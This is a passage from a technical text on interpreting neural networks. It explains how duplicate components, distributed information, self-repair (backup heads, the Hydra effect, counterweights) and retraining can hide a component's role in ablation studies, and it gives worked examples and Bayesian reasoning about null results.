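None of these experiments provides all four losses needed for a dissociation table comparing prediction of another agent's action with production of the network's own action in a single network. The agents with shared layers that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues built would be a good place to start. They produce both the prediction and the action from the same input, so differences in wording, answer format and token position could not explain a dissociation, though the researcher would still have to control for task difficulty and the choice of opponent.

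## Redundant and distributed computation

Ablating a component that the intact network uses can leave the network's answers unchanged, because the network has more than one way to supply what the task needs. Three arrangements can have this effect.

*Duplicate components* each write the same value. In the constructed game, two attention heads might both copy the other player's last pick to the end of the prompt. *Thinly spread information* comes from many components that each contribute little. A hundred neurons might each add 0.05 to a margin of 5 in favour of "blue", so removing one lowers the margin by 1%. *Alternative routes* reach the same answer through different computations. The network might find its winning move by predicting the other player's next pick and taking the opposite, and also by copying the last pick directly.

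Further ablation affects duplicated components, distributed information and alternative routes differently. If several components do the same job, removing them does no harm until the last one is gone. If information is spread thinly across many neurons, it degrades steadily as the researcher removes more of them. If the network can reach an answer by several routes, it still produces that answer until she has cut every route, though removing one component from each may be enough.

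Unlike self-repair, all three arrangements exist before ablation. The surviving components work exactly as before, so the subtractivity assumption can hold. But the fourth premise of the double-dissociation argument, that a network does not use a component it can do without, still fails.

### Two heads that write the same value

Suppose that heads A and B each write a signal of strength 4 to mark that the other player's last pick was red. Prediction and production both use the larger of the two signals, and each succeeds if that signal is at least 3. Ablating A alone leaves B's signal of 4, so both tasks still succeed, and the same is true of ablating B alone. Ablating both heads reduces the signal to 0, and the network performs at chance on both tasks.

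Two attention heads in a transformer could be redundant even though the residual stream adds their outputs. If each head writes 4 units in the same direction, the total is 8, but a later MLP block may respond fully to any total of 4 or more. The block's output is then the same whether one head is working or both.

Now let prediction use the sum of the two signals and require at least 6, while production continues to use the larger one.

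| Ablation | Signal for action prediction (sum) | Signal for action production (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either head halves the signal for prediction, so prediction fails while production is unaffected. The result is a single dissociation, even though both tasks use the same two heads.

Two more heads, C and D, are enough to produce a double dissociation. Suppose each marks that the other player alternates, which is information both tasks need. This time production uses the sum of their signals and prediction uses the larger one. Ablating A ruins only prediction, and ablating C ruins only production. Both tasks use all four heads, so P and Q are the same set.

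### Causes that make no difference alone

An ablation tests for counterfactual dependence, meaning whether the output would have been different without the component. David Lewis based a theory of causation on this relation in 1973. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why it can mislead researchers who study neural networks. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing just one makes no difference, and by this test neither rock broke the bottle.

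An event is *overdetermined* if it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies this idea to interventions on networks: a component may have had a role even if behaviour does not deteriorate when it is intervened on, because another sufficient cause was present. David Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

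When both tasks use the larger signal, either head A or head B is enough on its own. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes this structure as an OR gate, whose output stays on if either input is on, so disrupting one input changes nothing. An AND gate needs both inputs, so disrupting either one changes the output. Ablating one component at a time therefore identifies the inputs to an AND gate but misses the inputs to an OR gate.

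One might object that causes in a network come in degrees, so each should have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that a redundant cause may have a very small effect, and that researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold. He concedes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up. (He puts backup components that take over after an ablation in a separate category, preemption.)

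If effects usually add up, exact duplicates like A and B may be rare, and many null results may come from information spread thinly across many neurons. A researcher could detect a neuron that adds 0.05 to a margin of 5 by testing enough prompts, but more prompts would not reveal A's contribution to production, because ablating A alone does not change production.

### What networks lose when researchers delete their parts

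Early evidence of redundancy came from networks that classify images. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. A signal can pass through a block or skip it, so n blocks provide 2ⁿ paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested a trained 110-layer network with 54 blocks. Deleting a single block had no noticeable effect unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, and even then the damage was modest. In a 15-layer network of an older design with only one path, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

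Deleting ten of the 54 blocks left about one path in a thousand, but the error rate was only about 20 percent, compared with 90 percent for guessing among the ten kinds of image. This suggests that the network has alternative routes to the right answer, although the number of paths does not show how many could produce it alone.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that units selective for one class of image were not generally more important to the network than less selective units. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095 in networks that read handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks that classified small photographs, where the more selective units tended to matter less.

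Morcos and colleagues also argued that networks can learn to duplicate information when trained with *dropout*, a method that switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. A network with enough capacity can withstand dropout by copying information into other units, but training does not favour more copies than the dropout rate requires. As expected, networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the ablated fraction exceeded the fraction dropped during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks that had learned true labels.

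Language models can also keep most of their performance after losing many layers. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91 percent of its performance at a pruning ratio of 25 percent. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B kept over 75 percent accuracy with 22 percent of its layers removed. The researchers chose those layers by measuring how much accuracy fell without them. An earlier study chose layers by how little they changed their input and found a larger loss.

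These layers may still contribute to the output. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), nearly all layers seem to matter for the current output token, but computations in the second half of the network depend very little on one another. Deeper models appear to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that similar layers are close together in some model families and scattered throughout the network in others.

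Information can also be spread across many units within a layer. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log-probability. The paper attributes this small effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had distributed the distinction over many units.

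Larger ablations can help distinguish a computation spread across many components from one duplicated in them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1 percent of the measured gain from induction, while ablating equally many of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9 percent. Ablating another control set, which happened to include 222 of the 443 heads, destroyed 90.5 percent. If the 443 heads were duplicates, the 221 left intact should have been enough to preserve induction. The result looks more like a computation spread over many heads that depends on most of them.

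Networks are not redundant everywhere. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero about 1 percent of the parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for their importance across languages. The model's perplexity, in effect the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score only about 150,000, so the lesion had made the model confidently wrong.

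### The number of joint ablations

A researcher could ablate components together to find duplicates that single ablations miss. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets altogether, and she would have to test each one on both tasks. Testing every pair would expose A and B, but it would miss three heads that all wrote the same value. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) states that fully describing the causal effect of one path among k requires measuring it in 2^(k−1) contexts, one for each combination of the other paths being patched or left alone.

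Even testing every pair of components may take too long. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 4,065 features in one layer of a transformer trained on gene activity in cells, which took 17.7 hours. Ablating all 8,260,080 pairs of these features would take about four years at the same rate. Kendiukhov tested joint effects on eight sets of three features.

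Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did test every combination, but only for 12 neurons at a time, which gives 4,096 subsets. Some of these neurons were chosen because ablating or patching them individually had a large effect. Others were chosen because their effect was estimated to be large from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Neither method would select A for its role in production, because B's signal is enough when A is ablated alone or its signal is slightly reduced. Mueller suggests a compromise, a greedy search that builds up a set one component at a time. This would have the same problem at the first step, because nothing would identify A or B as the component to start with.

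Yavuz's results also show why one should distinguish changing an answer from producing it. He overwrote neurons with their values from a related question that had a different answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 neurons made the model prefer the other answer, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. If each subset could sustain the original answer alone, overwriting one would have left the other to sustain it, so this result does not make them duplicates.

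When only a few heads are involved, examining them in pairs can be informative. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs of ten GPT-2 heads on the task of naming who receives something. Three heads that had almost no effect individually contributed clearly in pairs.

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "redundant." When both tasks use the larger of the signals from A and B, ablating either component alone causes no loss, but ablating both causes total loss. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the word for the opposite pattern. In its small physics transformer, ablating two particular heads together caused a loss of 0.73, whereas their separate losses added up to 2.24. Kendiukhov likewise found that joint effects were smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 percent of comparisons, and took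 this as evidence of redundancy. But two components that are steps in one chain would also have a joint effect smaller than the sum, because ablating either one already breaks the chain. Each would have a large effect when ablated alone, so a study of single ablations would not miss either component.

### Redundancy in one task and not the other

A layer that a network can do without on one task may be important for another. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested the pruned model on two groups of tasks.

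| Layers removed | Average score, multiple choice | Average score, generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| 8 MLP layers | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Without the attention layers, the model did as well as before on multiple choice but lost about two fifths of its score on generated answers. This single dissociation does not show that multiple choice makes no use of those layers. He et al. attribute the difference to the tasks' demands, since multiple choice requires the model to compare a few options once, while generation requires it to choose repeatedly from the whole vocabulary, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues.

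Errors that accumulate during generation cannot fully explain the losses from deleting layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) reports that deleting certain single layers sharply reduced performance on mathematics and code, while summarisation, which also requires generating text, remained largely stable. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B impaired simple arithmetic even when only the first token of the answer was scored.

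Deleting a layer can improve performance on one task and severely reduce it on another. In *TELL-TALE* (2025), removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions to almost zero, whereas removing LLaMA's layer 3 improved its score on a set of hard arithmetic problems. Which layers seem dispensable also depends on the measure. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), they formed a continuous run in the middle and later part of the network when the measure was perplexity, but were more scattered when it was the margin on a task.

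Prediction and production can differ in redundancy even when their answers have the same format. In the constructed game, production may have a copying route that prediction lacks. How the network learned each task could also matter. If it memorised its own moves but learned a general rule for predicting the other player's, damage might impair production more than prediction, just as it impaired the memorising networks more in the experiments by Morcos and colleagues. Those experiments compared separate networks, so it is uncertain whether the same difference would appear between two tasks in one network.

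Redundancy also affects the search for circuits, which are parts of a network that can perform a task nearly as well as the whole. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique if two different ones meet this standard, and strongly non-unique if those two also share few connections. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), methods that remove connections one at a time have to keep one of several redundant pathways, and small differences between inputs can determine which one. Two circuits may therefore look specialised even though they perform the same computation. A researcher who extracts one circuit from prediction requests and another from production requests could find little overlap even if P and Q are the same set. To find out how much of the difference is due to the method, she could compare two circuits extracted from separate batches of prediction requests.

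## Self-repair, the Hydra effect and retraining after ablation

An ablation may do little harm even if no other component duplicates the missing output, because later components may compensate for the loss, as K and M did in the invented example when the researcher ablated head H. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass (one run of the network from prompt to answer) and doesn't change any weights.

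### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case comes from GPT-2-small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model performs the indirect-object task, which requires naming the person who receives something. If Mary and John go shopping and John gives away a drink, the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads in the later layers, which the researchers called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they ablated all three, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these backup name movers. They also found two heads that make the model less likely to output the correct name.

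Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Without the three name movers, the margin was still 2.29, largely because the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The more name movers they removed, the more the backups contributed. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

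McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a larger model on a different task. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts from a dataset called Counterfact, such as the name of a baseball player followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They ablated whole attention and MLP layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with outputs from other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with its total effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

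The difference came from the later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLP layers also lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

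When the researchers ablated layers near the middle of the network, later attention layers contributed more and MLP layers erased less, which together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The attention layers' growth mattered more after early ablations, but after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from the MLP layers erasing less.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup behaviour, which is plausible because dropout trains a network to cope with missing units. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

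### Measuring self-repair

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads while models read ordinary text from their training data. They measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the whole change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, ablating it makes ΔDE about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For head H in the earlier invented example, it is −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6.

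The measure can be negative. If removing a direct contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.8, later components have made the drop larger. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in several model families, mainly for heads in the later layers, on the 2 percent of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head still noticeably lowered the correct token's logit.

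Self-repair varies widely around these averages. When a single head was ablated, later components might restore almost none of its direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

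They think incomplete repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components matter to a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides half their effect. Incomplete repair is more of a problem for a dissociation study, which depends on small losses as well as large ones. If repair hides half of a loss in one task and nearly all of it in the other, the two tasks will appear to depend on the component to very different degrees.

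### Four ways to make up a loss

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head that supports the answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to make the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no component after it,

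Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

In an invented example, the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2 percent change in scale has repaired more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda observed this in the last layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, where only rescaling could compensate. Zeroing one head's output there sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it.

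They estimate that rescaling makes up about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw percentages were often extreme, and they regard the average as a rough indication.

In the constructed game, this last rescaling cannot correct a wrong answer, because it multiplies the logits of "red" and "blue" by the same factor (apart from a constant term in some models) and so leaves the larger one larger. It can therefore make one task look spared in a study that measures logits, but not in one that measures accuracy. If the margin after ablation is 10 in production and 2 in prediction, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the first and 0.04 to the second.

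Self-repair can also come from erasure, in which later neurons cancel part of a head's effect. Suppose a head's direct effect is to add x to the correct logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair. The last MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40 percent of the tokens they examined, the most responsive neuron alone restored at least 10 percent of the ablated head's direct effect. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of tokens.

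*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2-small that opposes earlier components in a similar way. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Across ordinary text, this behaviour accounts for 77 percent of the head's effect and makes the model's probabilities more accurate.

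The same head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found lowering the logit of the correct name, "Mary". It does this because the name movers favour "Mary", so ablating the name movers leaves the head less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. Backup heads, by contrast, do not strongly oppose the correct name in the intact model, and they begin to support it after the ablation.

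### Two shared heads that look separate

Self-repair alone can create a double dissociation if later components respond differently to prediction requests and production requests. Suppose that in the constructed network, heads X and Y each directly add 2.0 to the correct answer's margin in both tasks. After the researcher ablates X, later components restore 90 percent of its contribution to production but only 20 percent of its contribution to prediction. After she ablates Y, the percentages are the other way around. Ablating X therefore lowers the margin by 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 in production and 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 in prediction, while ablating Y lowers it by 1.6 in production and 0.2 in prediction.

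| Ablation | Loss of margin in action prediction | Loss of margin in action production |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.6 |

This is a crossover double dissociation, so damage to a single shared resource cannot explain it. It is also a reversed association, because both margins fall when she ablates X, but one margin is higher in the network without X than in the network without Y, and the other is lower. She could correctly conclude that more than one process is involved. But the differences come from the repair, and in the intact network both heads contribute equally to both tasks.

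Accuracy scores could show the same pattern. On any prompt where the intact margin is between 0.2 and 1.6, ablating X makes the prediction wrong but leaves the network's own move correct, while ablating Y does the opposite.

The table shows that later components can largely replace X in production and Y in prediction, but not X in prediction or Y in production. Knowing this would help somebody who wanted to understand how the network fails, or to stop it predicting while it went on playing. But the table doesn't show that X belongs only to P and Y only to Q.

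Measuring direct effects as well would reveal the problem, since ablating either head changes its direct effect by −2.0 in both tasks. The self-repair measure would be 0.4 where the loss is 1.6, and 1.8 where the loss is 0.2. Preventing the later components from responding would raise all four losses to 2.0.

These percentages are invented, and none of the studies described here compares how well a network repairs the loss of the same head in two tasks. Rushing and Nanda found differences in repair at least as large between individual tokens. Averages over whole tasks probably differ less, but prediction and production requests are different prompts, which can involve different erasure neurons. A researcher who searches hundreds of heads may well find a pair like X and Y. Retesting the pair on new prompts would not expose the mistake, because the difference in repair is real.

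### Why self-repair happens

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because a network in ordinary use never loses a layer, so backup for such a loss would seem to waste parameters. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which gives an advantage to networks that can tolerate the damage. This would act as a natural form of dropout, but they did not test the idea.

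Rushing and Nanda discuss an alternative, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the final answer and each layer tends to reduce the error. Several heads in different layers may then be able to do the same job. The first head to receive a signal that a name needs copying copies it and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal remains in the stream and a later head can act on it.

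Some of their observations fit this account. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin to copy names in the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2-medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect fell when they added the head's own output to its input, which is expected if that output also signals that the task is already done.

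They also give evidence against the hypothesis. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that carry out induction did not seem to benefit from repair. Some computations also take several coordinated steps, which a model could not easily repeat in layer after layer. However, Gong and colleagues' later results suggest that induction may have some backup. They ranked heads by how much their importance grew when other heads were missing. The ranking agreed weakly with direct measurements of repair in tests of induction and name copying, with an average of 0.12 where 1 would be perfect.

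### Opposition in the intact network

In these accounts, a later component takes over the ablated component's job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that later components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Their evidence comes from versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters, all newer than GPT-2 and Pythia.

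Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. One or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of each model's margin in favour of the right verdict. They varied the strength of the core's signal, λ, in steps. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and favours neither verdict. They then measured the contribution of each later unit r (a neuron or a direction in activation space) and fitted a line,

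E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope γ_r is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component that switches on only when the core fails would instead contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some threshold, and more below it.

Straight lines fitted to three values of λ explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation at two values that the researchers had held back, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2-small's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

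Counterweights would explain why a network can repair itself without ever needing to, because they already have a function in the intact model. Copy suppression, for example, corrects a tendency to repeat words. This account may also explain some of the noise. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set λ to a value that varies from prompt to prompt, so the same method removes more of the signal from some prompts than from others.

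However, the evidence is narrower than the claim. The researchers tested the four newer models on only one task, read the answer from a single token, and selected units whose output vectors favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate of 30 percent. Much of the difference may come from the methods, since removing a head often reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement does not necessarily do so. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed in GPT-2-small, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance.

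Whole layers oppose one another in a similar way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. The pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was not consistently present after 5 percent of training but had begun to appear by 21 percent.

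Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition, roughly linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes added a contribution in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. This looks like replacement rather than just a release of opposition. However, they warn that complete removal puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this last effect may have a separate cause. They found no such correction between layers in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers there.

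Two results favour the explanation that later components respond to a specific missing signal rather than to any sufficiently large disturbance. Gong and colleagues ablated 16 other sets of three heads, chosen so that ablating them did about as much damage as ablating the name movers. These ablations did not pick out the known backup heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model that combines attention with another kind of layer. Its control replacements were the same size as the real ablation but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Comparison with them showed that compensation depends on the block's content.

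### What counterweights imply for X and Y

If later components oppose X in the intact network, the small loss in production should be interpreted differently. Let x be X's direct contribution to production, which is 2.0 in the intact network and 0 after the ablation. Suppose all the repair in production comes from one later head, K, which contributes a − 0.9x.

| Contribution to the production margin | Backup (a = 1.8) | Counterweight (a = 0) |
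|---|---|---|
| X and K in the intact network | 2.0 + 0.0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| X and K after ablating X | 0.0 + 1.8 = 1.8 | 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.0 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The slope and the loss are the same in both columns. If K is a backup, X supplies 2.0 of the intact margin, so the small loss understates X's contribution. If K is a counterweight, it cancels nine tenths of what X adds even before the ablation, so the small loss accurately measures how much X changes production overall.

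X belongs to Q in either case, because its output affects the margin both directly and through K. But in the second case, the claim that "the network uses X in production" is weaker than it sounds, because removing both X and K would barely change the result. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by measuring K's direct effect in the intact network, which is zero if K is a backup and −1.8 if it is a counterweight.

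Many heads in GPT-2-small seem to fall between these extremes. The backup name movers contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and more when the name movers are missing. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, they can have a negative slope and still support the correct answer before any ablation.

### Subtractivity and redeployment

Self-repair within a forward pass does not violate subtractivity as Coltheart defines it, because the remaining components only receive different inputs and do not themselves change. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted support this, because the response after an ablation continues a pattern already present in the intact model.

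The outputs of the remaining components may still change in a way that compensates for the missing one. A researcher can therefore accept subtractivity and still reject the inference that a task doesn't use a component because ablating it leaves performance unimpaired.

The case for a violation is stronger when an ablation produces activations that no prompt could produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that training never prepares a model for such states, so its later layers may respond erratically. A later head might then produce an output that it never produces in normal operation. The weights would still determine that output, but performance that depends on it would be poor evidence about how the intact network does the task. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some apparent self-repair is an uninteresting side effect of this kind, as they think the rescaling is.

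Clinical compensation differs from both of these cases because it usually takes time. A patient who learns to pick fruit with her left hand has practised, and her brain has changed since the injury. A language model that compensates for an ablation during a forward pass does so without learning, and it will respond the same way the next time it receives the same prompt and ablation.

### Training an ablated network again

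A network trained further after ablation is a closer parallel to a patient months after a stroke. In 1996 Plaut retrained damaged copies of a network that maps written words to their meanings. The location of the damage considerably affected how much a copy relearned and how far its improvement extended to words left out of the retraining.

Large language models can also recover in this way. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) is about models that regain concepts after researchers remove them. If researchers keep the ablated components out of the network during retraining, whatever the model relearns must depend on the remaining components.

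Retraining changes weights, so the remaining components no longer follow the same rules as before. Subtractivity then fails in a way that it does not during a forward pass, because the network may now contain a computation that the intact one never had, even though no head or layer was added. The retrained network's abilities show what the remaining components can learn, which may have little to do with what they did before the ablation.

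Retraining can produce opposite deficits from identical lesions. In the four-stage version of the constructed network, prediction and production share eight evaluating components. Suppose the researcher deletes all eight from two copies, leaving both guessing on both tasks. She then trains one copy only on production requests and the other only on prediction requests. Against a player who alternates, the first copy can learn to repeat the other player's last pick, and the second can learn to give the pick from the round before that. Each copy then does well on the task it was retrained on and badly on the other, even though the two tasks shared the deleted components in the original network.

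Teuber's definition requires lesions at different sites, so it would exclude this pair. But two copies with different lesions and different retraining would satisfy it, and their opposite deficits could still come entirely from the retraining. Patients may differ in the same way. Someone who has to use tools every day after a stroke practises producing actions but may have little reason to practise recognising mimed ones.

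Retraining can also create an overlap between tasks that the original network did not have. Suppose a network has separate components for prediction and production, and the researcher deletes the ones for prediction and trains it again on prediction requests. Training adjusts whichever remaining weights reduce the error, including those of components that previously served only production. If the network comes to use these components for prediction too, ablating them later will harm both tasks.

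A researcher who wants evidence about the original network therefore has to test it before retraining any of its weights. The speed of relearning may still be informative. If an ablated network recovers its predictions after a few examples, the remaining components probably already carried most of the information it needed. That is compatible with shared machinery, but the network could also have carried the information without using it to predict.

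## How much a null ablation result shows

A network can use a component and still perform normally without it if other components already do the same job or later ones compensate. A null ablation result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and how weak depends first on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

### Four claims from one result

Suppose a researcher ablates head X in the constructed network and action production does not detectably change. She might cite this result in support of any of four claims:

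1. X is unnecessary for production.
2. Production does not use X.
3. Prediction and production do not share X.
4. Prediction and production share no components.

The first claim is the closest to what she observed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and gives ablation as the test. But she has tried only one substitute for X's output on one set of prompts, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that necessity is relative to the interventions and contexts tested. She also has to assume that the ablation removed X's contribution and that her measure would have shown a loss.

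The second claim needs a further assumption about the rest of the network, that no duplicate, alternative route or self-repair made up for X.

The third claim follows from the second, but it is of little interest unless prediction uses X, because a head that neither task uses is also not shared. The researcher also needs evidence that prediction relies on X, usually that prediction gets worse when she ablates it.

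The fourth claim covers every component in the network. Suppose she finds 20 heads whose ablation harms prediction, and none of them affects production. Her search would have missed any head that prediction uses but can do without, and those may be the very heads the two tasks share. For whole layers, the claim is improbable from the start, since Li and Subramani found MLP blocks common to all six of their tasks.

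### The probability of a null result

A null result favours separate machinery only to the extent that shared machinery would have made it less likely. Suppose the researcher knows ten heads that prediction uses and considers two hypotheses: production uses all ten, or it uses none. She thinks they are equally probable. She then ablates one of the heads and finds no change in production. If the machinery is separate, the probability of this result is 0.95, because noise or an unsuitable substitute would occasionally produce a loss. If the machinery is shared, call the probability q. By Bayes' theorem,

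Pr(separate | null result) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q).

If networks seldom compensate for a lost head, the probability q of a null result despite shared machinery might be 0.10, and a null result would raise the probability of separate machinery from 0.50 to 0.90. If they often compensate, q might be 0.70, and the same result would raise it only to 0.58. A researcher who has no idea of q therefore can't tell how strongly her null result supports separate machinery.

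A researcher can estimate q, the probability that ablating a head used in the production task gives a null result, by ablating heads she already knows the task uses, for instance because they have a large direct effect on its answers. If 14 of 20 such ablations give a null result, q is about 0.70. The estimate is rough because heads with large direct effects may differ from the ones she is asking about.

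She may not be able to make up for a high q by ablating the other nine heads as well, because all ten results come from one network and usually from one measure. If backup heads or an insensitive measure hid the first effect, they may hide the others too. If the ten results were independent, ten null results would multiply the odds by (0.95/0.70)¹⁰, or about 21, and the probability of separate machinery would be 0.955.

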